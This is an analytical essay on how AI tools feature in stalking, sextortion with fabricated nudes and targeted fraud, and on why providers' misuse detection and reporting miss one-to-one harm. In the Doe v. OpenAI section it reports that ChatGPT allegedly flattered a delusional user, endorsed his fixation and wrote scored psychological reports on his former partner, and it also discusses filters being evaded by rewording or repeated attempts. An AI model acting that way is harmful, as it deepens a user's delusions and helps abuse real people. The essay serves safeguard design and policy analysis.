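Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to enforce its rules. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can link this version's results to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised people may see them. This version also drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, so a group made up entirely of one user's conversations would stay in the results.

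Removing Clio's minimum group sizes doesn't help detect a user who is targeting one person if his conversations have already been grouped with a larger, harmless set. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is "not useful" for finding rare behaviour, even when it is very consequential, and give a single case of extreme misuse as an example.

The three cases of abuse that the paper describes in most detail all involved several accounts. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to start sexual role-play. In the third, a few accounts resold access to Claude. Anthropic removed the role-play accounts because they were coordinated, but says it generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of its rule against sexually explicit content. That seems reasonable for adult fiction, but a company that treated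 threats the same way would miss most one-to-one harm.

In the same paper, Claude also gave each conversation a "concern score" from 1 to 5, which doesn't depend on groups. The instructions reserve 5 for things like explicit threats of violence. On 200 conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged, Claude's ranking correlated strongly with human reviewers' (0.84). An entire Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so 100 million would have cost roughly $49,000. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to scoring conversations one at a time, though reviewing everything that scores highly is a much larger job.

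Anthropic checked its classifiers by comparing each group's average score with how often the classifiers flagged that group. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV. Tamkin and colleagues suspect this happened because CVs are full of personal information, which is also common in the "targeting or tracking behaviors" that Anthropic prohibits. If so, the classifiers were already picking up signs that a user was targeting a particular person, though not very precisely.

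### What threat reports include

AI companies also publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 and sorts it into seven harm areas: biological misuse, conventional weapons, surveillance, fraud, hacking, influence operations, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Neither harassment nor sextortion has its own category.

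This doesn't show that either is rare on Claude. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. Stalking a former partner is an old crime, and asking a chatbot to word the messages takes no technical skill, so it could be common and still never be chosen. Biological misuse has its own category and is presumably much rarer. Anthropic described the cases in its 2025 report as representative of broader patterns, but it chose them to illustrate emerging trends, so they weren't a random sample either.

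The categories don't prove that Anthropic ignores personal abuse. A stalker could appear under surveillance, and a romance scam would fit under fraud. The report mentions a network of fake dating apps, for instance. The company may also routinely ban abusive users without writing about them, and its ban totals wouldn't show that it does.

The report's investigators assess how much AI helped an attacker by looking at speed, scale and depth. Many of their findings are about volume, such as the theft of more than 300,000 national identity records, but they don't require a large number of victims. Anthropic also reported that the Russian espionage group behind that theft tried to take over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former Ukrainian officials. An abusive husband who tried to take over his wife's account would be using a similar method on a similar number of people. The difference is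 who the attacker and the victims are, so leaving out cases like his would be a decision about priorities.

### Ranking by severity

Companies don't rely on reach alone. In 2018, Facebook compared its removal queue to an emergency room, where "the most critical cases go first". "Critical" might partly mean likely to spread, but companies clearly act on some harms regardless of audience size, most notably child abuse.

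In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house. Over 2 million concerned shared photos and videos, which hash matching can help find. But more than 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, a category that includes an adult asking a child for sexual images or trying to meet one. Many of those were presumably cases of one-to-one harm, which Meta could report without waiting for a conversation to reach a large audience.

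A company can measure prevalence and still act on a single private case. But if it judges its performance by prevalence, that measure won't reflect any success against blackmail, and adjusting the sample won't fix this. The company could multiply each view by a severity score, but each blackmail message would need to count as much as 4,000 views of the fake video for the two problems to carry equal weight. Counting the people targeted would be simpler. The video targeted one politician and the messages targeted 500 people, so removing the video would deal with one case out of 501.

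Hash matching can't recognise a new image, and the research version of Clio is designed to hide what any single user does. Both limits are built into the tools. The safety version of Clio is less restricted, because Anthropic has removed the rule that hides small groups, but it still works by finding similarities across many conversations. Companies have much more freedom to choose which harms get a classifier, who reads the highest-scoring conversations, and what goes into a threat report.

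Apart from the legal duty to report it, child abuse material differs from most one-to-one harm because a sexual image of a child is abuse regardless of who sends it or what the recipient thinks. By contrast, a reviewer often can't tell whether a message from one adult to another is a threat without knowing what happened between them.

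## Harassment and stalking of a named person

The history between two people matters most in stalking cases, because each of a stalker's messages can look harmless alone. American federal law therefore treats cyberstalking as a course of conduct, meaning a series of acts that puts someone in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or causes substantial emotional distress. An automated check on a chatbot often covers only a single message, so it can miss a pattern that a prosecutor could show a jury with eight months of emails.

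A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much a provider might know about a stalker and still leave his account open.

### Doe v. OpenAI

The woman suing, identified in court papers as Jane Doe, alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, used ChatGPT to stalk and humiliate her for much of 2025. In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), her lawyers acknowledge that she had no direct access to his chat logs and pieced the story together from documents he sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, and emails to OpenAI on which he secretly copied her. What follows is her side's account, and no court has ruled on whether it is true.

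The man spent months talking to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired, and came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. ChatGPT allegedly called his work a "remarkable breakthrough" and treated helicopters near his home as a sign that somebody was watching him. In July 2025, Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He emailed back that ChatGPT scored him "as a level 10 in sanity". He added that it used to disagree with him about his health but had changed after "thousands of hours" of his input.

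After Doe ended the relationship, he also asked ChatGPT to analyse the break-up, and it produced dozens of reports on her psychology. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Another described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". Several named a citation style that sounded like the American Psychological Association's but doesn't exist. He sent reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

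Around 28 August, OpenAI told him it was deactivating his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding its decision and would consider no further appeals. The next day it said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologised for any inconvenience and restored his access.

OpenAI's human reviewer may have been right that the man wasn't interested in weapons, although Doe's lawyers say the reviewer overruled a correct alarm. Doe didn't know what had set off the flag, but one of the man's files was on "Aerosol Mechanics, Airway Biology", subjects that a classifier for chemical or biological weapons might easily pick up. If Doe's allegations are true, though, his account was full of material about her, and the only flag she knows of was for a kind of harm with many victims.

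Her lawyers also write that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when OpenAI reviewed it. Their evidence is a screenshot that the man sent Doe around 25 September, almost four weeks after he got his account back, so the reviewer may not have seen either conversation. The second title is probably less sinister than it sounds. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh guesses in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that it refers to the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnoea suffocates her foetus. One of the man's files has almost exactly that title.

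The emails he sent after the reinstatement are better evidence of what OpenAI could have noticed, because they don't depend on the chat logs. He complained to its Trust and Safety Team that he still didn't have his paid subscription back, and included a link to a ChatGPT report that scored Doe under her full name. On 31 August, OpenAI advised him to check that he was logged in to the correct account. He answered that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read.

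On 13 November he emailed OpenAI again, this time about wrongdoing he believed he had uncovered in the medical literature, and again copied Doe. She forwarded the email to the same addresses. She gave his name and email address, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the reports and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. The next day, someone who signed as "Jomar" replied from the support address that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more.

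Few victims could write a notice as specific as Doe's. She knew which chatbot and account he was using only because he kept copying her on his correspondence.

The threats then became more direct. On 30 December he left a voicemail wondering whether somebody had killed and buried her, and the next day he warned that she might not walk away "with your legs intact". Later that day he had ChatGPT convert a sentence into Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain text. The sentence said Doe had disappeared and he had no evidence she was alive. He sent the encoded text to her and her family and told them to paste it into any AI to read it. On 6 January 2026 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Doe says the campaign twice led her to consider suicide.

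Police arrested him less than two weeks later, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to move him there from jail. On 8 April the court ordered his release and dismissed the charges, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026). There was a separate warrant for his arrest for misdemeanour electronic harassment and stalking.

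Doe sued the next day and asked for an emergency order requiring OpenAI to block the man, tell her if he tried to return, warn anyone else he had threatened and the police, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI offered to suspend his accounts and take some steps to stop him opening new ones. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a 6 May hearing on a longer ban, and to give the logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was a temporary precaution and didn't decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

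An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) said the company was reviewing the filing, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI also said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was "first informed of the situation". That date is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November, unless by "the situation" OpenAI meant the man's release or the coming lawsuit.

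At the hearing, OpenAI argued that barring someone from using ChatGPT for any purpose could violate his free speech rights. Volokh also sees a serious First Amendment problem, partly because the man wasn't a party to the case and had no chance to object. He says the problem wouldn't arise if OpenAI chose to cut off the user itself. So OpenAI had more legal freedom to act on Doe's notice in November than the judge had in April.

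### Three ways ChatGPT may have helped

If Doe's account is accurate, ChatGPT affirmed the man's fixation on her, produced material that looked credible, and let him produce far more of it than he could have written alone. A safeguard that checks one message at a time would struggle with each of these for a different reason.

The scored reports are the easiest to detect. A classifier could check both the request, in which a man asks for a structured assessment of his former partner, and the reply, which puts her full name next to clinical terms and a failing grade. According to Doe's lawyers, OpenAI's rules already prohibited profiling people and "social scoring", so the classifier could have enforced an existing policy, but it wouldn't have shown that he was sending the results to her managers.

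Such a classifier would also flag some people who need help. A woman leaving an abusive husband might list what he did and ask whether it amounts to gaslighting, a dual-use request that her husband could also make about her. Doe wants the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. Under such an order, the woman could still describe what happened and get advice, provided the chatbot didn't diagnose her husband. Doe's lawyers also suggest the model could decline to characterise real, named people at all, which would rule out much ordinary help, such as drafting a job reference.

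Affirmation is much harder to detect in a single message. After the man insulted Doe, ChatGPT allegedly called this a "strategic move" that would protect them both from further distress. That is terrible advice, but it contains no threat for a classifier to detect. He might only have asked for help understanding an argument.

The man remarked that ChatGPT used to disagree with him, so a tester who asked the same question in a fresh conversation might have seen the model push back and concluded that it was safe. According to Doe's lawyers, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions". To detect a fixation, a provider has to compare what someone asks over weeks or months, which means reading far more about its users' private lives. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, so the case isn't good evidence of how newer models would respond.

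The fortieth report looks much like the first when each message is checked separately. Only a count across the account would show that one man had generated dozens of documents about the same woman. It still wouldn't show how many people received them, because he sent them by other means.

However, a stalker doesn't need AI to send a lot of messages. Prosecutors said Percy Bryant called his victim about 600 times in one week, according to KIRO 7's *Man sentenced to 80 months in cyberstalking case made 600 harassing calls* (2026). Redialing takes seconds, but a long, formal report takes hours to write, and AI removes most of that work. Doe could block her stalker's number, but she couldn't stop her clients from receiving a report about her.

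The Base64 message shows that AI sometimes adds little, since free websites do the same conversion instantly. Checking the request would have revealed a routine technical task and an odd sentence about a missing woman, which could have come from a crime novel. The sentence became a threat because of who sent it and what he had said to her earlier that day.

Checks on individual messages should work better when a user spells out a violent plan. *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) reports that a Florida court gave Darren Zhou eight years' probation after he used ChatGPT to plan to kidnap, sexually assault and murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI had alerted the FBI. Such a plan is presumably recognisable from a few messages, even though it concerns only one victim, but Doe's former boyfriend may never have typed anything so explicit.

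### Encouragement and impersonation

Brett Dadig, an aspiring influencer from near Pittsburgh, used ChatGPT mainly for encouragement, as far as the public record shows. Prosecutors charged him with three counts of cyberstalking in November 2025, and a grand jury indicted him on 14 counts the following month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025). He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026. CBS News' *Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer pleads guilty to stalking 11 women* reports that his 11 victims came from five states. He had met most of them at gyms.

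Dadig turned up uninvited at women's homes and businesses, followed them from work, posted their private information online and talked about breaking their jaws. In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

Prosecutors alleged that Dadig treated ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend". According to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, the chatbot encouraged him to continue his podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms to find women. But Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* attributes that claim to Dadig himself. His guilty plea establishes that he stalked the women, but not that he described ChatGPT's replies accurately. If he was looking for approval,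 he may well have exaggerated how much he received. FindLaw notes that prosecutors did not accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing.

Much of Dadig's abuse was also public. He talked about the women on his podcast, where any listener could hear and report it. ChatGPT's encouragement was private, and to someone who hadn't heard the podcast, its replies might have looked like advice to a lonely man about his career and where to meet people.

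James Florence, from Massachusetts, used AI to impersonate his victim, a university professor. He built chatbots that posed as her on websites where users design their own characters, and supplied her personal details, including her home address. The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers and invited them to her house. In early 2025 he agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking.

Dadig's chatbot talked only to him, while Florence's chatbots posed as his victim in conversations with other people. If any of those people had gone to her house, they would have become part of the harassment, perhaps without knowing it. An automated check might mistake a stranger's chat with one of these characters for ordinary sexual role-play, which some of the sites allow. Florence's instructions to the chatbots were more revealing because they included a real woman's address, which an invented character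 would have little use for. A site could check for a real person's address when someone creates a character, before any stranger talks to it.

Offenders also use AI to make images of the people they harass, as James Strahler did. In June 2026 a New York man appeared in court on federal cyberstalking charges over what officials called a months-long campaign against a Georgia college student. WDEF's *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026) reports that the accusations include AI-generated nudes and racist messages. Such images are easier to recognise as abuse than a psychological report, because a model can refuse to make fake nudes of real people without any information about the user's relationship to them.

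### How common it is

Court cases can't show how common AI-assisted harassment is. Like the incident databases, they include only abuse that came to light, and journalists tend to report the cases where AI played a memorable part.

The survey figure closest to this kind of abuse is the 2.2% of people in ten countries who said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. It covers the creation of images, so it counts those the offender showed only to the victim together with those posted publicly. It also leaves out text, so Doe could truthfully have answered no despite receiving dozens of AI-written reports about herself.

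The survey in which 7% of people reported online stalking covers stalking more directly, but Thomas and colleagues finished it in 2018, before ChatGPT existed. The two figures can't be combined to estimate how many stalkers use AI, because they describe different harms and different years.

A better survey would first ask whether one person had repeatedly contacted, threatened or followed the respondent. It would then ask what the offender sent, who else received it, and why the respondent thought AI had been involved. The last question matters because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. The text of Doe's reports attributed them to an "Analytical AI Framework", but an ordinary threatening email contains no such clue. The survey would therefore probably undercount AI-written text, and might count some messages that victims wrongly blamed on AI.

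### The case that AI changes little

Stalkers did nearly all of this before chatbots. In November 2020, Kaleb Levicky sent many messages through an Instagram account and several phone numbers, and he was later sentenced to 37 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Carmichaels Man Sentenced to 3 Years for Cyberstalking*. John Hart harassed and intimidated his former girlfriend between May and August 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. He was sentenced to eight years and one month for cyberstalking and obstruction of justice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Colorado Man Sentenced for Cyberstalking Three Individuals in Hawaii and Obstructing Justice*. That is about twice as long as Dadig's sentence. These cases show that stalking could be very serious without a chatbot, although sentences depend on too many things to measure harm.

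This objection is persuasive about threats and about the number of messages. Doe's former boyfriend made his most frightening threats by voicemail and text, and nothing in her account suggests he needed ChatGPT's help with them.

It is less persuasive about the reports. A jealous man could always write to his ex-girlfriend's employer, but few could produce dozens of documents in the style of a forensic psychologist. Whether that style did more damage is unclear, and a short, calm letter might have hurt her more. Some of her colleagues may have taken the scores seriously, while others may have read that the analysis was worth "$3,000/hr" and decided that the sender was unwell.

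The hardest question is whether ChatGPT made the man more fixated on Doe. He may have become ill for unrelated reasons, and his long, constant conversations with ChatGPT may have been a symptom. The records of those conversations would also fit Doe's explanation, which is that the chatbot kept telling him he was right when a friend might have told him to leave her alone. Both could be true. Her lawyers can't settle this with the reports he sent her, because those don't show what he believed before ChatGPT produced them.

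Comparing the dates in his chat logs with the dates of his emails, voicemails and threats could help test Doe's case. If he often opened ChatGPT in a calm mood and threatened Doe soon after it endorsed his complaints, that would support her case. If he was usually furious already and asked only for better wording, ChatGPT would look more like a writing tool. One man's logs couldn't establish how chatbots affect stalkers in general, but they would be much better evidence than his own account of what ChatGPT told him.

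To learn about stalkers in general, researchers would need to compare many cases with and without AI, matched for the relationship between the two people and any history of violence. They could check whether the AI-assisted campaigns lasted longer, involved more of the victim's friends and colleagues, or more often led to a physical confrontation. Even a clear difference might not be caused by AI, because the most obsessive stalkers may also use chatbots the most.

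The effect of credible-looking documents is easier to test. Researchers could invent accusations against a fictional person, so that nobody real is harmed, and show them to some volunteers as an angry email and to others as a scored psychological report. They could then ask both groups whether they would still hire the person accused.

Providers could also study what happens after they ban someone for harassment. If victims who had reported the user were willing to keep a record, the provider could learn whether the contact stopped, continued in a cruder form or got worse. Doe's case can't be used to learn this, because the August ban lasted only about a day.

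## Sextortion with fabricated images

A sexual image is much easier to recognise than a stalker's threat, so fake nudes should be one of the easier one-to-one harms to prevent, at least when someone asks an AI tool to make one. Once the image exists, the rest of the crime may be a few private messages.

### Two ways to get an image

A young Australian man named Sam experienced the older kind of sextortion, which relies on a real picture. AAP's *tech platforms warned to fix sextortian blind spots* reports that someone he took for a woman asked him for an explicit picture and promised it would stay "just between us". He reluctantly sent one, and the account's owner then demanded $200 and threatened to show it to his friends.

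The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, sees the same pattern among boys under 18. IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* describes offenders who suggest swapping pictures with a boy, who often thinks he is talking to someone his own age. The offenders turn aggressive as soon as he sends one. Some then put the picture next to the boy's face and a list of his social media contacts, with text calling him a sex offender.

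An offender who fakes a sexual image doesn't have to talk the victim into sending one. Fallon McNulty works at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation. In Axios' *AI's darkest turn*, she describes scammers who contact children they have never spoken to and show them a sexual image made from a profile picture.

| Stage | With a real image | With a fake image |
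|---|---|---|
| Contact | The offender meets the victim, often on a dating or social media service | The offender needs only a way to send the threat |
| Trust | They talk, often moving to a second service | The offender skips this stage |
| Image | The victim sends a picture, or the offender secretly records one | The offender makes one from a public photograph |
| Threat | The offender threatens to send it to people the victim knows | The same |
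| Payment | The offender says how much to pay and where | The same |

Some cases probably fall between the two columns. An offender might chat with someone for a week, get only an ordinary selfie, and alter it.

Fabricated images defeat the precaution of never taking a naked picture of yourself, which used to work fairly well. A 13-year-old boy surveyed by Thorn, an American child-protection charity, said he had never taken one, so nobody would have one to threaten him with.

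### What investigators lose

Wyss and colleagues compared the two versions of sextortion using an invented case. In the older version, Alice meets Eve on a dating platform, they move to a messaging service and exchange pictures, and Eve then demands money. This follows earlier research in which most sextortion victims had contact with the offender on at least two platforms. Each platform may have asked Eve for different details when she signed up, so police can combine the companies' records. A longer conversation also gives her more chances to reveal something about herself by mistake.

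If Eve makes a fake instead, police have fewer ways to find her, and may have only one account and a few messages to work with. The AI service's records and the files on her phone can add evidence against her, but usually only after police have identified her.

If the image file had a label naming the service that made the picture, police would know which company to approach. But a label stored in the file's metadata, rather than in the picture itself, would be lost if Eve sent a screenshot.

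Wyss and colleagues reason from scenarios rather than police files, and reports of real cases fit their account only partly. McNulty says that contact between offender and victim once lasted days or even years, while financial sextortion of a teenager can now take a few hours. Offenders may be faster because they skip the conversation, though practised scammers with a good script could also have become faster without AI. But NCMEC (2026) finds that many offenders are moving conversations more quickly to private messaging and encrypted apps. They would have little reason to do this if they didn't need the conversation, so sextortion that relies on conversation is evidently still common.

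The payment stage stays visible in both versions because the offender has to tell the victim where to send the money and then collect it. Even a victim who refuses to pay may have an account name or payment address to give the police. This evidence has limits, since a $200 payment looks like any other transfer to the bank handling it, and some offenders ask for gift cards.

It also exists only when the offender wants money. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in late 2024. About a quarter said someone had threatened to share a sexual image of them before they turned 18. Of these 285 victims, 22% had faced a demand for money, 39% a demand for more sexual images, and 25% pressure to stay in or return to a relationship. Demands for money were more common among boys and young men (36%) than among girls and young women (13%).

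Most of these young victims therefore had no payment for police to trace. But 36% of all the victims knew the offender offline, usually as a partner, a friend or someone from school, and in those cases police may not need a payment record to identify the offender.

### Why the threat works without publication

A victim has to decide what to do before anyone else has seen the picture. He knows it is fake, but he can only guess whether his friends would believe him, and even those who did would still have seen it. McNulty says scammers exploit this uncertainty by telling children, "No one is going to believe this isn't you."

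NCMEC warns that paying rarely stops the blackmail. A boy who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the offender will send the image to his whole class may still find it sensible to pay $200, if he thinks the image would ruin his life and assumes that paying removes the risk. A promise to delete a fake protects him even less than a promise to delete a real picture, because the offender can make another from the same public photo.

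The offender may have little to gain from publishing the image. Once the boy's friends have seen it, the offender has less to threaten him with, and more people have evidence to give the police. Some offenders do carry out their threats, perhaps to punish a victim or to frighten the next one, but the scheme can make money without publication.

Sextortion doesn't require a good fake. In Thorn's survey, 23% of victims said someone had used a picture of another person and falsely claimed it showed the victim. A 13-year-old girl said a bully at school had done this to her.

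Fakes could eventually make sextortion less effective. If everyone knows that anybody's photo can be turned into a nude, a person whose real picture leaks can say it is fake. This might help an adult with a sensible employer, but it would probably help a 14-year-old much less, because classmates can be cruel about a picture even when they know it is fake.

Elijah Heacock, an American teenager, received a text message with an AI-generated nude of himself and a demand for $3,000 to keep it from his friends and family. He died by suicide shortly afterwards, according to CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*. His parents, who found the messages on his phone, had never heard of sextortion before the investigation into his death. The FBI estimates that at least 20 young people have died by suicide because of sextortion since 2021. That figure covers all sextortion,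 not only cases with fake images.

### How much sextortion involves AI

NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion of children and teenagers in 2025, or 137 a day, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. These are the largest counts, but they combine real and fake images, so they don't show how often the images were fabricated. Most reports came from online services rather than the public, so the total also depends on how hard companies look for sextortion.

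NCMEC separately counts reports that involve generative AI, which grew by 1,325% from 2023 to 2024, according to Axios. That count covers every kind of child exploitation. In testimony to the US Senate, Coffren (2025) lists financial sextortion and the use of generative AI against children as separate crimes with dramatic increases. Both could grow quickly whether they overlap a lot or hardly at all.

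Report Remove, a British helpline that the IWF runs with the counselling service Childline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. Since 2025, children have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives totals for 2025 and the first half of 2026 of 397 and 420 reports of images that children thought were fake, roughly a doubling of the rate. These counts rely on the child's own judgement and include ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

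The same helpline recorded 394 reports of sextortion in 2025, according to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). These made up 34% of the reports in which analysts confirmed illegal imagery, up from 23% the year before. The total number of confirmed reports also grew, so the number of sextortion reports rose much faster than their share. IWF's *‘On-demand premium access’ to children’s suffering as gangs reap profits* puts the rise at 127%, including a few reports that reached the charity by other routes. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* says that sextortion reports had passed the 2025 total by October 2026, and that 95% of them involved boys.

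The IWF acknowledges that some of this growth may reflect greater awareness of the helpline. But analysts label a report as sextortion only if the child mentions it or the image shows it, so they will miss some cases.

The 397 reports of fakes and the 394 reports of sextortion do not necessarily involve the same children, because the first number covers every report and the second covers only those with confirmed illegal imagery. Among the confirmed reports, 221 involved a suspected fake. Fakes could therefore account for anywhere from 0% of confirmed sextortion, if none of those 221 were sextortion cases, to 56%, if all of them were.

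The rapid growth in AI-made abuse images doesn't settle the matter either, because most of them are probably part of a problem other than sextortion. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF identified 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Where analysts recorded age and sex, 98% of the images showed girls, whereas almost all of Report Remove's sextortion cases involve boys.

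*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites an analysis by Thorn and NCMEC of reports about financial sextortion of children. Among the reports where the offender's tactics were identifiable, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual images.

In Thorn's survey, 13% of victims said someone had used AI to make a deepfake nude of them and threatened to share it. That is about 37 people, so sampling error alone could move the figure by about four percentage points either way. The figure covers all kinds of demands, not only those for money.

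The ten-country survey of adults behind the 2.2% figure for generated intimate images appears to have covered sextortion too. According to Thorn, about one in seven people had experienced it, and slightly more than one in five of those aged 18 to 24. If the 2.2% and one-in-seven figures come from the same survey, at most about 15% of the adults who had experienced sextortion (2.2% divided by 14.3%) could also have reported a generated image, and some of those images may have had nothing to do with blackmail.

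A reasonable guess from these three figures is that about one in eight sextortion cases in 2023 and 2024 involved a fake image of the victim. The figures agree more closely than one would expect, since they describe different people and different demands, and "fabricated" can include images made without AI. Two of them also rely on victims knowing how the offender got the image.

The share is probably higher now. Image tools have improved since then, and the rate of reports of suspected fakes to the British helpline has roughly doubled. Some of the older people in Thorn's survey were describing threats from their early teens, before good image generators were widely available. However, victims of a fake may be more willing to come forward than people who sent a real picture, because they have done nothing they might feel ashamed of. That would make fakes look more common in reports than they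 are.

All these estimates concern only the image. An offender could also use AI to write messages, translate them or make photos of an invented girlfriend, and the victim might never know. In Thorn's survey, 45% of victims who knew the offender only online believed that person had lied about who they were, but that figure doesn't show how many of the lies involved AI.

### Stopping the image before it exists

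An AI provider has roughly three chances to intervene before the victim receives anything: when it trains the model, when a user uploads a photo with a request, and when the image is finished.

Developers can remove abuse images from a model's training data. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that not every developer does this, and that a model trained on both innocent pictures of children and sexual images of adults may still be able to combine the two. They cite research in which careful selection of training data made models harder to tamper with, although a determined person could still undo the protection by training the model further.

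The second chance matters most for private individuals. A model may be able to generate a film star's face from her name, but its training data probably has no photos of a particular schoolteacher, so the offender has to supply one. The simplest strict rule is to refuse to make a sexual image from any uploaded photo of a person. The provider then doesn't have to work out who the person is or whether they agreed.

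Some adults would like such a picture of themselves, and this rule would turn them away. An exception for people who consent would require the provider to check both the person's identity and their consent, because a blackmailer would tick a box falsely claiming that the photo was of him. Losing this feature seems a minor drawback for a general-purpose service.

A classifier can score the finished image before the user sees it, which gives the provider another chance to catch a request whose wording disguised its purpose.

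These checks need to be very reliable because a blackmailer needs only one image. Suppose a service blocks 95% of attempts and an offender tries 20 times. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability that he gets at least one image is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. Blocking 99% of attempts would reduce this to 18%. Alternatively, the service could keep blocking 95% but suspend his access to image editing after three blocked attempts, which would reduce it to 14%, at least until he opened another account. A provider that reports only the share of requests it refuses would make the first of these systems look much safer than it is.

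Stricter checks will also block some innocent requests, such as brightening a beach photo. But a user whose request is blocked loses very little, much less than someone a company wrongly bans or reports to the police. Providers can therefore tolerate more false alarms here than in most other kinds of misuse detection.

None of this works on a nudification tool, because its purpose is to make the image. Governments can ban such tools, as the EU has, and other companies can make them harder to find. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn told CBS News that searching for how to make a nude of someone brings up apps and websites, so search engines could do more. App stores and payment companies could also refuse to deal with the tools' makers. Meta's count of the nudification ads it removed doesn't show how many fakes the removals prevented.

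There is little public evidence of how well any of these measures works. According to CBS News, a handful of major AI companies have agreed to Thorn's principles for safer design, but their agreement doesn't show that they have reduced abuse. AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026) reports that recent changes by technology companies have not stopped the surge in sextortion, and that some have made young people more vulnerable.

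The IWF wants companies to evaluate image models before releasing them. A useful evaluation could use photos of consenting adults and let testers keep rewording their requests. The company would publish how many testers eventually got a sexual image and how often the service refused ordinary edits. Repeating the test after each update would show whether the new version was easier to misuse.

Even very good results would apply only to services the provider controls. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that someone who downloads an open-weight image model can switch off a built-in filter with minor changes to the code.

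If fakes are used in about one case in eight, perfect safeguards at every AI company would not prevent the other seven. Some offenders who could no longer make a fake would pass off a stranger's picture as the victim's, or go back to tricking victims into sending real pictures, which nudity blocking on phones might prevent. But an offender who needs a real picture has to talk to the victim first, which takes time, leaves more evidence and gives the victim a chance to stop replying.

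## Fraud written for one person

An offender may spend a week winning a stranger's trust in order to blackmail them and still get nothing. Fraudsters also risk wasting their time this way, and that risk used to protect most people from scams written specially for them.

In a 2010 paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research divided attacks by how their costs grow. A scalable attack, such as a spam email, costs little more to send to a million people than to a thousand. The cost of a targeted attack rises with each extra victim, because somebody has to do separate work on each one. A targeted attacker therefore can't afford to try everybody. He needs victims who are worth far more than average, and he has to recognise them in advance, which is difficult because he can't see strangers' bank balances.

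### What cheap labour changes

A fraudster deciding whether to approach someone can use a simple formula:

$$\text{expected profit per target} = (\text{chance of success} \times \text{amount gained}) - \text{cost of the attempt}$$

Suppose a fraudster has a 1% chance of getting $2,000 from each person he approaches, so an attempt brings in $20 on average. If researching and writing to each person costs $40 in labour, he loses $20 per attempt. If software does the same work for $0.50, he makes $19.50.

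The lower cost also makes more people worth approaching. At $40 an attempt and a 1% chance of success, Herley's attacker needs victims who can lose more than $4,000, so he has to find rich ones. At $0.50 an attempt and the same success rate, the threshold falls to $50, and the attacker hardly needs to be selective.

If he approaches 10,000 people at the lower price, he spends $5,000, defrauds about 100 of them and takes $200,000. The campaign is as large as a spam run, but each recipient can get a different message about their own job, town or late husband.

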